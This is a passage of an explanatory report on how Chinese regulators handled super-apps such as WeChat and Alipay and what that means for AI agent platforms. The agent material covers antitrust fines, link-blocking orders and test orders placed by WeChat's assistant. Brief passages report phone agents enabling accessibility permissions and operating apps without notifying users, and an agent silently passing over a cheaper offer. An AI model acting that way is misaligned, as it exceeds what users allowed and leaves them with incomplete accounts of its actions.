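# What Chinese super-app regulation shows about governing AI agent platforms

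## What are super-apps and AI agent platforms, and who regulates them in China?

A super-app is a mobile app that combines messaging or payment with services from many other firms. The two leading examples are WeChat and Alipay, both Chinese. WeChat, owned by the technology company Tencent, began as a messaging app. Alipay, run by an affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba, began as a payment service. People in China use them to chat, pay, order food, hail taxis and settle electricity bills without leaving the app, and customers have trouble finding shops that aren't on them.

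Since 2021, Chinese regulators have tried to restrain the companies behind super-apps. They have punished platforms for forcing merchants to sell only through them, ordered platforms to stop blocking links to rivals, and required them to police the small programs that other firms run inside their apps and to register their recommendation algorithms. AI agents entered the same market in 2025 and 2026. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks for a user, such as ordering, booking or paying. Some agents operate super-apps from outside, and others are part of them. Either way, an agent that shops across many services sits between one buyer and thousands of sellers, much as WeChat does.

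### WeChat's size and parts

WeChat had 1.449 billion monthly active accounts at the end of September 2026, 2% more than a year earlier, according to *腾讯微信及WeChat合并月活账户数同比增长2%* (2026), a 第一财经 financial news report on Tencent's results. The figure combines Weixin, the mainland Chinese edition, with the edition for the rest of the world.

Most of WeChat's functions beyond messaging run in mini-programs, which are small applications, including ones made by other firms, that users open inside a super-app without installing them separately. No one seems to publish an exact count, but 财联社's newswire report *微信“小微”来了！数百万个小程序有了AI“总控台”* (2026) puts the number at "several million". QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app traffic, counted 968 million users of WeChat mini-programs in October 2026, as reported in 快科技's *9.68亿人在用 微信小程序用户TOP30公布* (2026). The three largest each had more than 500 million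 monthly users: one for topping up phone credit, one for shopping at the online retailer JD.com, and one for paying household bills. The phone top-up service, with about 745 million users, carries Tencent's own name, so Tencent both runs the platform and offers services on it.

According to QuestMobile figures reported in *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量半年报告* (杨, 2026), WeChat had 962 million monthly mini-program users in June 2026, compared with 650 million for Alipay and 297 million for the video app Douyin. Across all platforms, 1.023 billion people used mini-programs, so most of them used more than one platform's.

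On an earnings call in late 2025, Tencent's president, Liu Chiping, listed the parts of WeChat that would make it a good home for an agent. According to *实测微信AI“小微”* (甄, 2026), by a reporter for the Southern Metropolis Daily group, he named communication and social contacts, content such as public accounts and short video, mini-programs that cover most of what people do online, shops, and near-instant payment. People also reach many government services through mini-programs. Liu was promoting the company to investors, but his list is accurate, and it also shows what a regulator has to monitor.

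Apple and Google came to control app distribution by making phones and operating systems, but Tencent became dominant without doing either. *On super apps and app stores* (Jia, Nieborg and Poell, 2022) attributes Tencent's dominance to its app store, its investments in other companies, and WeChat, which gave outside firms the tools to build services and the means to distribute them. The paper draws on Plantin and de Seta's earlier argument that WeChat had turned from an app into a platform and then into infrastructure, meaning something so widespread that daily life depends on it. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) says that developers in China build for WeChat or Alipay the way American developers build for Apple or Windows, and that the two apps are walled gardens that share little data and rarely connect to outside services.

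A company in this position is usually called a gatekeeper, meaning a platform that businesses must use to reach their customers and that sets the terms for using it.

### Buying a coffee in a mini-program

Suppose someone in Guangzhou wants an iced coconut latte from Luckin, a Chinese coffee chain, and orders it by hand in WeChat.

Users first have to find the shop. They can search in WeChat, scan a code on a poster, tap a link a friend sent in a chat, or return to a mini-program they have used before. WeChat runs all of these paths. It ranks the search results and decides whether a link in a chat opens.

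Next, the mini-program has to identify the customer, which it does largely through WeChat. WeChat confirms the customer's identity and gives the merchant an identifier that works only for that merchant's services, so the customer doesn't create an account with a new password. If the merchant wants a phone number or delivery address, it asks through a WeChat prompt, and the customer agrees or refuses.

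Luckin, a coffee chain, writes its WeChat menu and sets the prices, but the menu runs inside WeChat's software. Merchants like Luckin can use only the functions that WeChat makes available to developers, and WeChat reviews their code before the public can use it.

When the customer pays, WeChat Pay opens on top of the menu. The customer confirms with a password or a fingerprint, usually without noticing that they have left the merchant's page, and Tencent's payment company passes the money on for a fee.

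The last form of control is WeChat's power to restrict a mini-program or take it down when something goes wrong, which cuts the merchant off from search, login and checkout at once. Tencent's press release *Weixin Brand Protection Report Marks a Decade of Partnership, Trust, and Progress* (2026) reports that the number of livestream rooms the company closed on its own initiative to protect brands rose more than fivefold in 2025. These were sales broadcasts rather than mini-programs, and the figure is Tencent's own, but it suggests that the operator routinely removes sellers without waiting for a complaint.

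When a customer orders through WeChat, Luckin still controls the recipe, price and stock, and makes the drink. WeChat controls nearly everything between the customer and the counter, but the customer chooses the coffee from the menu.

### The same coffee through an agent

An AI agent platform is a service on which one AI agent handles a user's transactions with many providers. In June 2026, WeChat began testing one, an assistant named Xiaowei. 甄 used it to order a drink.

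甄 asked for a coconut latte from the nearest Luckin, without ice or added sugar. The assistant found a branch nearby and replied that the drink came only iced or hot, perhaps because the recipe assumes ice. It offered to order the drink iced, order it hot, or try another shop, and 甄 chose iced. The assistant showed the order and asked 甄 to type a confirmation. A mini-program then opened with the options already filled in, and 甄 had only to settle the address and pay.

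甄 had named Luckin and hadn't mentioned Meituan, but the mini-program that opened belonged to Meituan, a big Chinese food-delivery company. This may be because Meituan was the first company to connect its services to WeChat's AI. Even so, someone other than the customer chose the sales channel. Luckin would have reason to care about that choice even if the customer didn't, because delivery platforms typically charge restaurants commission.

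In *14亿微信用户的AI助手内测中 “小微”能干啥？*, 王 (2026), another newspaper reporter, describes asking the same assistant for a beef pizza from Pizza Hut. It opened the chain's official mini-program and stopped at the privacy terms, which 王 had to accept. It then found the list price of 89 yuan, checked 26 coupons, calculated that the cheapest combination would come to about 90.5 yuan including delivery, and filled in the home address stored in WeChat. 王 only had to press the payment button. But the assistant did not mention that the same page offered two pizzas for 89 yuan, which 王 thought a human shopper would have seen at a glance.

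The first visible difference between a super-app and an agent is that a super-app shows options for the user to choose from, while an agent chooses and acts, then shows the user the result. An agent told to buy one pizza can follow that instruction without mentioning an offer on the page. A user who never looks at the page can't tell whether the agent overlooked the offer or its owner preferred not to show it.

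Self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own or its partners' services above competitors', is harder for a regulator to detect in an AI agent than in a super-app. An official who suspects WeChat of it can search for coffee on an ordinary phone and record the order of the results. An agent may give only one suggestion, which might differ for the next user, so the official would need the operator's internal records.

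Super-apps and agents differ only in part. A super-app's search page is already a selection, and few people scroll to the bottom of it, while an agent still leaves many decisions to the user. When 甄 asked the agent in a single instruction to order coffee, call a taxi and message a friend, it asked which of several addresses the taxi should go to and required a separate confirmation for each task. So far the agent has taken over choosing services, but the user still handles payment. *微信AI这一步，正在重排中国AI的入口战* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, expects merchants to respond by working less on their position in mini-program search and more on being easy for an agent to call. *WeChat May Become AI Gatekeeper for 1.4 Billion China Users*, in the newsletter voiceofcontext, concludes that Tencent now gets to decide which services the agent brings up and which it skips.

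### Three routes from an agent to a shop

How an agent reaches a merchant's service determines who is able to refuse it.

With screen operation, the agent reads the app's screen and taps on it like a person, so the app doesn't need to supply an interface. The best-known case is the Doubao phone, a smartphone by ByteDance and ZTE released in December 2025. Within days, several of China's biggest apps had blocked its built-in agent. In principle screen operation works on any app, because the app's owner doesn't have to cooperate or even know, which is also why people object to it. Sacks reported that banks could not tell the agent's actions from the customer's. On many phones the agent gets access through the accessibility service, a function meant for people who can't use a touchscreen in the ordinary way. Sacks also described a Chinese research institute's tests of six smartphones with AI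 agents, which found that the agents could switch on accessibility permissions, read everything on the screen and operate it without notifying the user. Some phones switched the permission off after the task, but others left it on after the agent had hailed a taxi.

The second route is an interface, or API, that an app's owner provides so that other software can use the app's functions on agreed terms. An outside agent, meaning one run by another firm, sends a structured request and gets a structured answer, and it can use only the functions the owner makes available. Many developers in both China and the United States use the Model Context Protocol, a common format for these connections that the American AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. In March 2026, according to Sacks, the map app Gaode supported the protocol and Meituan did not, so an agent could use it to get directions to a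 restaurant but not to order food through Meituan. WeChat has opened a narrow interface to phone makers, starting with Honor. According to 甄, the plan was for a phone's voice assistant to start WeChat calls or send WeChat messages.

This route satisfies the principle known in Chinese debate as double authorisation, which requires an agent to have the consent of both the user and the app it operates. With screen operation, the agent has only the user's consent.

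An in-house agent is one that the super-app runs inside its own system. Xiaowei is one, and Alipay began testing its own in the same month. Tencent doesn't need another platform's permission to put an agent into WeChat, but merchants still have to opt in, and since 8 June 2026 they have had two ways to do it. In the automatic mode, a developer turns on a setting, and WeChat reads the mini-program's source code, works out what each page does and lets its AI operate the pages directly. In the development mode, the merchant writes its own functions for the AI to call, and WeChat assesses them first. A writer at 虎嗅网 thought the automatic mode would spread quickly but be harder to control, and that the development mode was better suited to payments, bookings and medical services.

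In the development mode, a merchant's software replies to the AI after every step, and WeChat wants each reply to state what has happened before it states what to do next. *微信发布Skill 文档，数百万小程序，一夜之间变成了 AI 的手和脚* (2026), a reading of WeChat's instructions for developers by the technology site 爱范儿, explains why. If the reply contains only the next action, the AI may take "show the order card" as preparation for another call and continue past the point where the user should have confirmed. Whether a customer is asked before an order goes through can therefore depend on how the merchant's programmer words a reply.

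Merchants also have more reason to give access to the super-app's own agent than to an outside one. Meituan, which had no open interface for outside agents in March, was testing with WeChat's AI in June along with the ride-hailing company Didi and two travel sites, according to China Economic Review's *WeChat to integrate AI agent for food delivery, ride hailing apps* (2026). Meituan already had a mini-program on WeChat, so joining took little extra work, and staying out while competitors joined could have lost it orders.

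### Who regulates what

No single Chinese authority oversees a super-app. Four national agencies and the courts share the work, each under its own laws.

| Authority | What it controls | Main law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the market regulator | Monopolies, mergers, unfair competition, online trade | Anti-Monopoly Law (in force since 2008, amended 2022) |
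| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet content and data regulator | Online content, personal data, registration of algorithms and AI services | Personal Information Protection Law (2021) |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Telecoms and internet licences, conduct of apps on phones, blocking between services | Telecommunications Regulations (2000) |
| People's Bank of China, the central bank | Licences and rules for payment companies, including those behind WeChat Pay and Alipay | Regulations on non-bank payment institutions (2024) |
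| Courts | Lawsuits between companies, and between users and companies | Anti-Unfair Competition Law (revised 2025) and Civil Code (2021) |

The agencies' powers overlap. If WeChat won't open a rival's link, MIIT can treat that as a disturbance of the internet market, SAMR can treat it as an abuse of dominance, and the rival can sue for unfair competition. The coffee order also involves several authorities. The ranking that put one shop first concerns SAMR and CAC, the address stored in WeChat concerns CAC, the payment concerns the central bank, and a dispute over a wrong drink may go to court. An agent doesn't bring in a new authority, but it combines these steps in one conversation, while each agency still looks only at its own part.

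MIIT has often relied on administrative guidance, meaning instructions that officials give to companies, frequently in a meeting, without a formal penalty decision. SAMR has a stronger tool because the Anti-Monopoly Law lets it fine a company that abuses a dominant position up to 10% of its previous year's sales.

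## How did regulators stop platforms from locking in merchants?

Exclusive dealing, known in China as "choose one of two", means that a platform makes merchants sell only through it. SAMR fined two of the country's biggest platforms for it in 2021 and a third in 2026. Before these fines, the best-known court case on exclusive dealing had ended in the platform's favor.

### Tencent wins in 2014

In November 2010 Tencent told users that its messaging program QQ would stop working on any computer that also ran software from Qihoo 360, a security company it was feuding with. Qihoo sued for abuse of dominance and asked for 150 million yuan. It lost in a Guangdong court in 2013 and again at the Supreme People's Court in October 2014.

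The judges put Tencent's share of instant messaging in mainland China above 80%. Under the Anti-Monopoly Law, a company with at least half a market counts as dominant unless it can show otherwise. The judges accepted that Tencent was not dominant because messaging was free, people used several programs at once, and new competitors kept arriving. The ban lasted about a day, and that month Microsoft's rival program MSN gained more than 20 million users. Messaging did change fast, as the judges expected, but the newcomer that changed it most was Tencent's own WeChat.

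The judgment made a large market share look like weak evidence against an internet company. An AI agent platform could make the same defence more strongly, because consumer agents are mostly free, the market is very young, and a user can install several in an afternoon.

In February 2021 the State Council's anti-monopoly committee issued antitrust guidelines for platforms. These let officials measure a platform's market share by active users, clicks or time spent as well as by sales, which suits services that are free to users. Officials could also treat "choose one of two" as exclusive dealing when a platform punished merchants for selling on rival platforms by pushing them down the search results, cutting their traffic or keeping their deposits. Rewards for exclusivity, such as subsidies or extra traffic, also counted if they clearly shut out competition. The amended Anti-Monopoly Law,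 in force since August 2022, bars dominant companies from using data, algorithms, technology or platform rules to abuse their position.

### The Alibaba decision

SAMR opened its case against Alibaba on 24 December 2020 and decided it on 10 April 2021, 107 days later.

Officials defined the market as online retail platform services in mainland China. They excluded physical shops because merchants on a platform reach the whole country at any hour, have different costs and can use data to find buyers. The choice mattered because Alibaba had a far smaller share of all Chinese retail.

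They then found that between 2015 and 2019, Alibaba's share of the fees such platforms earned fell from 86% to 71% and its share of the goods sold through them fell from 76% to about 62%, though both stayed above half. The officials also looked at what tied merchants to Alibaba. Merchants had built up customers, reviews and transaction records there that they couldn't take elsewhere, and Alibaba used search and recommendations to decide which merchants shoppers saw. It also had logistics, payment and cloud computing businesses supporting it. Much of this would also apply to WeChat and its mini-programs.

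SAMR found that since 2015 Alibaba had forbidden important merchants to open shops on rival platforms or join rivals' sales promotions. Alibaba put some of these demands in contracts, and its staff made others only orally. The company monitored compliance with staff and software, and merchants who disobeyed lost their places in promotions or dropped in search results. Alibaba argued that merchants had signed voluntarily and got special resources in return. SAMR answered that some had not signed willingly and that many had received nothing in return.

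SAMR fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan, 4% of its 2019 sales in China (455.712 billion yuan). The law allowed a fine of 1% to 10% of those sales, or about 4.6 billion to 45.6 billion yuan. SAMR said it had weighed the nature, gravity and duration of the conduct, along with Alibaba's cooperation, but it did not publish a formula for arriving at 4%.

### Meituan, Tencent Music and the 34 platforms

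In October 2021 SAMR fined Meituan 3.442 billion yuan, 3% of its 2020 domestic sales of 114.748 billion yuan. Since 2018 Meituan had charged higher commission to restaurants that wouldn't sign exclusively, or delayed putting them online, and it had taken deposits from those that signed. SAMR ordered it to return 1.289 billion yuan of these deposits.

The Tencent Music case concerned suppliers. In 2016 Tencent took control of a rival music company without notifying the authorities, and SAMR calculated that the combined business held more than 80% of the exclusive music catalogue. In July 2021 SAMR fined Tencent 500,000 yuan, then the legal maximum for failing to notify a merger, but the accompanying order mattered much more. Tencent had 30 days to give up its exclusive licences, apart from short exclusives on new songs and limited deals with independent musicians. It also had to stop paying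 record labels large advances that rivals couldn't match, and stop demanding better terms than competitors got.

SAMR used merger conditions on Tencent again in 2026. Tencent had agreed in June 2025, through its music arm, to buy Ximalaya, a podcast and audiobook platform. After an eleven-month review, SAMR approved the purchase on 12 May 2026 with five conditions. One bars the companies from raising prices, lowering service quality or adding unreasonable terms without justification, according to Lifang & Partners (2026). Merger review lets the regulator set terms before any lock-in happens. This may suit AI agents, because their makers could expand into services by buying the companies that provide them.

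Most platforms never faced a case. On 13 April 2021, three days after the Alibaba decision, SAMR, CAC and the tax authority called in 34 internet companies for administrative guidance. The companies had one month to inspect themselves and correct any problems they found, and they published pledges to comply. SAMR put the companies it had punished through a longer procedure called supervised rectification, under which Alibaba had to file a compliance report every year for three years. In August 2024 SAMR announced that Alibaba had completed the process and fully stopped "choose one of two".

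### The draft that would have graded platforms

On 29 October 2021 SAMR published two draft guidelines that would have sorted platforms by size in advance and given the largest ones extra duties. SAMR would not have had to wait for an abuse and prove dominance first.

Under the draft, a "super platform" needed at least 500 million users a year in China, at least two kinds of platform business, a market value of at least 1 trillion yuan, and a strong ability to restrict merchants' access to consumers. WeChat's owner would have qualified easily. A "large platform" needed 50 million users and a value of 100 billion yuan. Super platforms would have had to treat their own services and other firms' services equally, refrain from using merchants' non-public data against them, open up to other platforms where they could do so safely, and assess their own risks every year. The draft would in effect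 have banned self-preferencing without requiring a dominance case.

SAMR seems never to have issued a final version. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2026), an American law firm's annual review, lists seven new competition instruments from 2025 and early 2026, none of which grades platforms by size. SAMR's December 2026 plans for the years to 2030 include new platform guidelines, but according to Legal Daily's *市场监管总局：依法规制平台企业新型垄断行为* (2026), these concern conduct such as algorithmic collusion and lowest-price clauses. Data law does set size thresholds. Since January 2025, national regulations on network data have put extra duties on platforms with 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly users, if their business is complex and their data matters to the country.

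China still has no competition rule that applies to a company simply because it is a gatekeeper. If Tencent's agent favours Tencent's partners, SAMR has to prove that Tencent is dominant and has abused that dominance, or apply a narrower rule.

### Guidelines and summonses in 2026

SAMR issued antitrust compliance guidelines for platforms on 13 February 2026. They are not legally binding. Caixin's *China Takes Aim at Online Platforms’ Monopolistic Practices* (2026) counts eight kinds of risky conduct. Caixin and Gibson Dunn between them name seven:

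- collusion between platforms through algorithms
- helping merchants to form anti-competitive agreements
- unfairly high prices
- selling below cost
- "choose one of two"
- clauses that guarantee the platform the lowest price
- discriminatory treatment

The remaining item in SAMR's November 2025 draft was blocking, such as refusing to open a rival's links. Other authorities had already tried to end this practice by direct order.

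On the same day SAMR summoned seven platforms: Alibaba, Tencent, Douyin, Baidu, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Shangou, which is Alibaba's fast-delivery service. Officials warned them about aggressive promotions, according to Caixin's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026). The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* (2026) suggests the meeting may have been specifically about the "red envelopes", or cash gifts, that the companies had been giving away before the Chinese New Year to promote AI products. If so, SAMR intervened in the competition over AI assistants while the companies were still paying to attract their first users.

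Food delivery was the larger problem. JD.com entered the business in early 2025, Alibaba expanded its own service, and both used subsidies to compete with Meituan. SAMR summoned the companies in May and July 2025, and the national anti-monopoly commission's office then examined the whole industry. The office found that platforms had used their capital to seize market share and had pulled merchants into subsidy campaigns (Dai, 2026, *我国将规范外卖平台补贴行为 征求意见稿出台*, Xinhua).

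Qianlong's *外卖平台，不得如此“补贴”！* (2026) cites figures from the state broadcaster CCTV. The three platforms spent an extra 156.8 billion yuan on marketing in the last nine months of 2025, and the subsidy war reduced their profits by about 173 billion yuan over the year. In one campaign, the merchant had to put in 6 yuan before the platform added 1. In another, a restaurant received 1.25 yuan for an 18-yuan plate of dumplings.

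In June 2026, SAMR released ten draft rules. Under the draft, platforms could not force merchants to join subsidy campaigns or bear the cost, and would have to publish where the money came from. Comments closed on 17 July, and no final version seems to have come out since. In September the authorities opened investigations into a Meituan subsidiary and an Alibaba travel subsidiary. The Meituan case rests on unfair-competition law, which doesn't require proof of dominance, although The Straits Times reported it under the headline *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations* (2026).

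### The Trip.com decision

SAMR addressed exclusive dealing again in its case against Trip.com, China's largest online travel company and the owner of the booking sites Ctrip and Qunar. Hotels complained about the practice through 2025. SAMR opened an investigation in January 2026 and issued its decision on 25 July.

Trip.com held more than half of the online hotel-booking market by transaction value and revenue from 2020 to 2025, so its dominance was fairly easy to show. Its conduct was harder to prove because the exclusivity wasn't always written into the contracts. According to *A Costly Trip* (2026), a briefing on the case by the law firm Slaughter and May, officials examined algorithm code and more than 10,000 gigabytes of electronic data and consulted outside technical experts.

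Regulators found that Trip.com sorted hotels into tiers. Hotels with a "special" label got extra traffic but had to sell their online rooms only through Trip.com. If they sold rooms elsewhere online, Trip.com warned them, then reduced their exposure, and in some cases removed them. Hotels with a "gold" label had to give Trip.com a better price than its rivals, and hotels with no label could not charge less elsewhere. Trip.com used software to monitor prices on other sites and to cut hotels' prices in the back-end system without their consent.

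Jiao Haitao, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued in China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026) that a lowest-price rule prevents a rival with lower commission from offering cheaper rooms. Trip.com argued that the rule benefited consumers. Suppose Trip.com takes 15% of a 300-yuan room and a new site takes 5%. The hotel keeps 255 yuan on Trip.com. If it charged 270 yuan on the new site, it would keep 256.5 yuan and the guest would save 30. But the rule would force the hotel to charge 270 yuan on Trip.com too, where it would keep only 229.5. So the hotel leaves the price at 300 yuan everywhere, and the new site can't attract guests with a lower price.

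SAMR confiscated 1.658 billion yuan of commission that Trip.com had earned on bookings where it had reduced the hotel's price. It confiscated nothing for the exclusivity, because it couldn't work out which bookings had resulted from it. SAMR also fined Trip.com 7.5% of its 46.958 billion yuan in domestic sales, as Chen (2026) reported in *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty*.

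| | Alibaba | Meituan | Trip.com |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision | April 2021 | October 2021 | July 2026 |
| Market | Online retail platforms | Online food delivery platforms | Online hotel-booking platforms |
| Conduct since | 2015 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Domestic sales (yuan) | 455.712 billion (2019) | 114.748 billion (2020) | 46.958 billion (2025) |
| Rate | 4% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Fine (yuan) | 18.228 billion | 3.442 billion | 3.521 billion |
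| Illegal gains confiscated (yuan) | None | None | 1.658 billion |
| Deposits to return (yuan) | None | 1.289 billion | 122.78 million |

The Trip.com case is probably the most useful of these for anyone supervising agents. An agent could have the same effect as the "special" label by rarely suggesting hotels that also sell elsewhere, and officials would have no label to find. Detecting this requires the operator's code and records, and SAMR has now shown that it can get such material and build a case on it within about six months. But SAMR had a large advantage because the hotels received warnings and so knew what Trip.com was doing to them. A café that an agent stops suggesting may see its sales fall without knowing why.

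Proving dominance would be the other difficulty, but newer rules may help. Since April 2026, binding rules on platform pricing have barred platforms from demanding the lowest price or imposing automatic price-matching. SAMR can enforce these rules without proving dominance, so they could apply to an agent platform with few users. The penalties are much smaller, with a maximum of 2 million yuan under the E-commerce Law for serious restrictions on merchants.

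### What changed for merchants, rivals and investors

Explicit "choose one of two" contracts seem to have become rarer. Starbucks, whose delivery partner in China had been Alibaba since 2018, joined Meituan in January 2022, though it is unclear how much the fines influenced this. In December 2023, Alibaba's rival JD.com won 1 billion yuan from it in a lawsuit that followed SAMR's decision. Hotels may also sue Trip.com, and a guesthouse association in Yunnan had said it would do so even before the Trip.com decision.

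The effect on competition is harder to judge. Alibaba has lost ground to Pinduoduo and Douyin since 2021, but SAMR's figures show that its share was also falling while exclusivity was in force. Food delivery gives somewhat better evidence. In 2025 JD.com could sign up restaurants in a market where Meituan had once locked many of them in, which would probably have been harder in 2020. But the competition that followed also cost restaurants money, because a restaurant that is free to join three platforms can come under pressure from all three to pay for discounts.

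Investors lost heavily in 2021, but antitrust was only part of the reason. Around the same time, the government stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, which runs Alipay, opened a security review of Didi and banned most for-profit school tutoring. Uncertainty seems to have hurt share prices more than the fines did. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 6% on the first trading day after its penalty. Most of the fall in Trip.com's shares came while investors waited for the regulator's decision. They dropped more than 40%, from over HK$600 at the start of 2026 to HK$342.60 the day before it.

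### Campaigns or quick results?

The best-known criticism of this record comes from Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, who makes it most fully in her book *High Wire* (2024). She argues that the way power is distributed in China makes tech regulation swing between neglect and excess. In her account, agencies leave platforms alone while the leadership wants growth. Once leaders signal displeasure, agencies compete to show how strictly they can enforce the rules, and courts do little to restrain them. When the economy suffers, leaders signal that they want a change, and the agencies retreat.

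The dates fit her account quite well. In 2015, JD.com complained to the authorities about Alibaba's exclusive dealing. SAMR opened its case five years later, two months after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. After the Meituan fine, SAMR brought no comparable case against a big platform for almost five years. The main exception was the academic database CNKI, which it fined 87.6 million yuan in 2022. SAMR's fines and confiscations in monopoly cases came to 653 million yuan in 2025, according to a June bulletin from Lifang & Partners (2026). The Alibaba and Meituan fines together were 33 times that amount.

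Defenders of the 2021 campaign can answer that it worked quickly. Qihoo spent years in court and lost, while SAMR ended Alibaba's exclusivity in under four months and got 34 companies to inspect themselves within another month. A merchant who depends on a platform needs relief soon, and even a well-reasoned decision may come too late after seven years. This argument is fair for the companies SAMR pursued but weaker for the rest of the market, because Trip.com was running its exclusive tier while the 34 companies were publishing their pledges in 2021, and kept it for five more years.

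Observers disagree about whether 2026 is another campaign. On 11 June regulators made at least four enforcement announcements, and the Beijing market regulator summoned five shopping platforms. Taobao, for example, had advertised a "10 billion yuan subsidy" without confirming that it had spent 10 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). In *'Not a crackdown'* (Chen, 2026), the economist Zhu Tian says that this isn't a crackdown but that memories of 2021 explain the worry. Shi Jianzhong, who helps lead the state's antitrust expert group, called the Trip.com case a sign of routine enforcement, according to Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026).

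The Trip.com investigation looks more routine than the 2021 cases. It began with complaints from hotels, and the decision rests on a detailed technical record. But even lawyers who advise companies on this law find it hard to predict. Slaughter and May's *中国反垄断法发展动态* (2026), a guide for clients, warns that parts of the Anti-Monopoly Law leave wide room for interpretation and that enforcement practice may keep changing. On 2 December 2026 Wang Shizhong, who heads SAMR's competition coordination department, promised rules on how officials set penalties in monopoly cases, so that they treat similar conduct alike. SAMR has not yet written those rules, so a platform's lawyers can only guess why it fined Meituan 3% and Trip.com 7.5%.

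## Did ordering super-apps to open up to rivals work?

SAMR's fines dealt with how platforms treated merchants, but platforms also shut each other out. In mid-2021, a WeChat user who received a link to a shirt on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, couldn't tap it to see the shirt. That September, MIIT told the big platforms to stop blocking each other's links. It was asking for a basic kind of interoperability, the ability of services owned by different firms to link to and work with each other.

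The order partly worked. Rivals' links began to open in private chats within days, but WeChat kept the power to set the conditions. Payments, which a different regulator oversees, opened further.

### Why WeChat blocked links

Caixin's *Chinese Internet Firms Told to Tear Down 'Walls'* (2021) describes how WeChat repeatedly blocked competitors of Didi, a ride-hailing company in which WeChat's owner, Tencent, was an early investor. In 2014 WeChat barred Uber's official accounts, saying Uber hadn't filed the right paperwork. A year later it blocked Yidao, a ride-hailing app backed by the search company Baidu, just after Yidao had added a price comparison feature. WeChat said it did so because Yidao asked users to share promotional content. Yidao replied, "Who gave WeChat permission to play God?" During the pandemic WeChat also blocked DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace chat app, citing user privacy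 and security.

Any of these reasons could have been true, since spam and data theft are real problems on a messaging service. But WeChat was deciding cases in which its owner had a stake, and a company that lost had no quick way to appeal.

Taobao and Douyin were the largest targets. WeChat users had to copy a Taobao link into a browser to open it, and had to save a Douyin video to their phone and upload it again to share it, according to Sixth Tone's 2019 report *Lawyer Sues Tencent for Restricting Competitors' Links in WeChat*. By Douyin's account, as summarised in Mondaq's *Chinese court accepts case against Tencent filed by Douyin*, WeChat restricted more than 30 short-video apps in April 2018 in the name of regulating short video. Later that year it lifted the limits for Kuaishou, in which Tencent had invested, and for Tencent's own Weishi, but not for Douyin.

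The other companies also restricted their rivals. Taobao didn't accept WeChat Pay, and ByteDance, which owns Douyin, barred some influencers from sending their followers to WeChat. The Chinese law firm Zhong Lun explains why in *Blocking external links, a monopoly issue or not?*. Chat, shopping and video apps offer different services but all sell users' attention to advertisers, so a link that takes a user elsewhere gives some of that attention to a competitor. Open links can also let a rival collect data about the platform's users.

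### Douyin v. Tencent

Douyin first sued Tencent over the blocking in a Fuzhou court in September 2019, under unfair-competition law. Tencent answered that the case was a contract dispute and belonged in Shenzhen, its home city, because Douyin had accepted WeChat's developer terms. The Fuzhou court agreed in December 2020, according to Global Times' *ByteDance withdraws lawsuit against Tencent at Fujian Court* (2021). By then the two companies had spent fifteen months arguing over which court should hear the case, and Douyin dropped it early the next year.

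On 2 February 2021 Douyin sued again, this time in Beijing under the Anti-Monopoly Law, asking for 90 million yuan and an order to stop the blocking. Tencent called the claim false and said Douyin had improperly obtained WeChat users' personal information. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court accepted the case five days later but doesn't seem to have published a judgment. A separate suit by a Douyin user also moved slowly. In April 2024 Tencent was still contesting where that case should be heard, before the Supreme People's Court, according to MLex's *Douyin user's antitrust lawsuit against Tencent awaits trial in China's top court* (2024).

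Zhong Lun thought Douyin would have trouble winning its antitrust case against Tencent. Douyin had to define a market and show that Tencent dominated it, and the 2014 Qihoo judgment was an unfavorable precedent. It then had to show that the blocking shut out competition, but it had become hugely popular without WeChat's links and could hardly call them indispensable. Finally, it had to rebut Tencent's argument about user data. Zhong Lun concluded that an industry regulator might handle the problem more efficiently than antitrust law.

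### MIIT's order of September 2021

In July 2021, MIIT had already opened a six-month campaign against misconduct by internet companies and told 25 of them to inspect themselves for problems that included link blocking. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Tech Companies Vow to Tear Down Their 'Walled Garden'* (2021) reports that some of the companies hadn't grasped the issue or were unsure what to do. On 9 September the ministry called in Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and others and gave them until 17 September to stop blocking links.

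This was administrative guidance, so MIIT didn't have to define a market, prove dominance or issue a penalty decision. It also set a test of what compliance meant, which CGTN's *China urges internet companies to rectify link blocking issues* (2021) describes. The test had three parts:

- Links to the same type of product or service must look and work the same way.
- A lawful link must open as a page inside the app.
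- The platform may not add extra steps, such as making the user copy the link into a browser.

If a link to a shirt on JD.com opens in WeChat with one tap, a link to the same shirt on Taobao must too, and anyone with a phone can check whether it does.

At a press conference on 13 September, Zhao Zhiguo, who headed MIIT's bureau for information and communications, said the ministry would check compliance itself. Officials would log complaints and follow them up with site visits, tests of links and technical inspections. Zhao threatened to penalise companies that didn't comply, but he didn't promise to publish the results of the checks.

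The officials left the platforms ways to limit what they opened. Zhao objected only to blocking "without proper reason" and accepted that companies would fix the problem in stages. At the same event the minister, Xiao Yaqing, called internet security the bottom line. Four days later Tencent announced it would open WeChat with "security as the bottom line".

### What opened, and when

Tencent met the deadline with a first phase. From 17 September, according to its statement in Zhitong Financial, an investor news service, users with the latest version of WeChat could open outside links in one-to-one chats. Tencent said group chats would have to wait because a link there reaches many people at once, and it wanted to develop tools that let users choose. It also set up a channel for complaints about outside links and planned a credit rating for them. Although MIIT had ordered Tencent to admit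 its rivals, Tencent was setting the conditions for admitting them. These included preventing excessive access to private data, excessive marketing and "induced sharing", which means rewarding or pressing users to pass a link on.

In the second phase, on 29 November, WeChat removed the warning page that had appeared whenever a user tapped an outside link, according to Ge's *WeChat unblocks more links to rival apps and websites*. It also announced a trial of shopping links in group chats.

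| Where the link appears | Before 17 September 2021 | From 17 September | From 29 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-to-one chat | Copy into a browser | Opens after a warning page | Opens directly |
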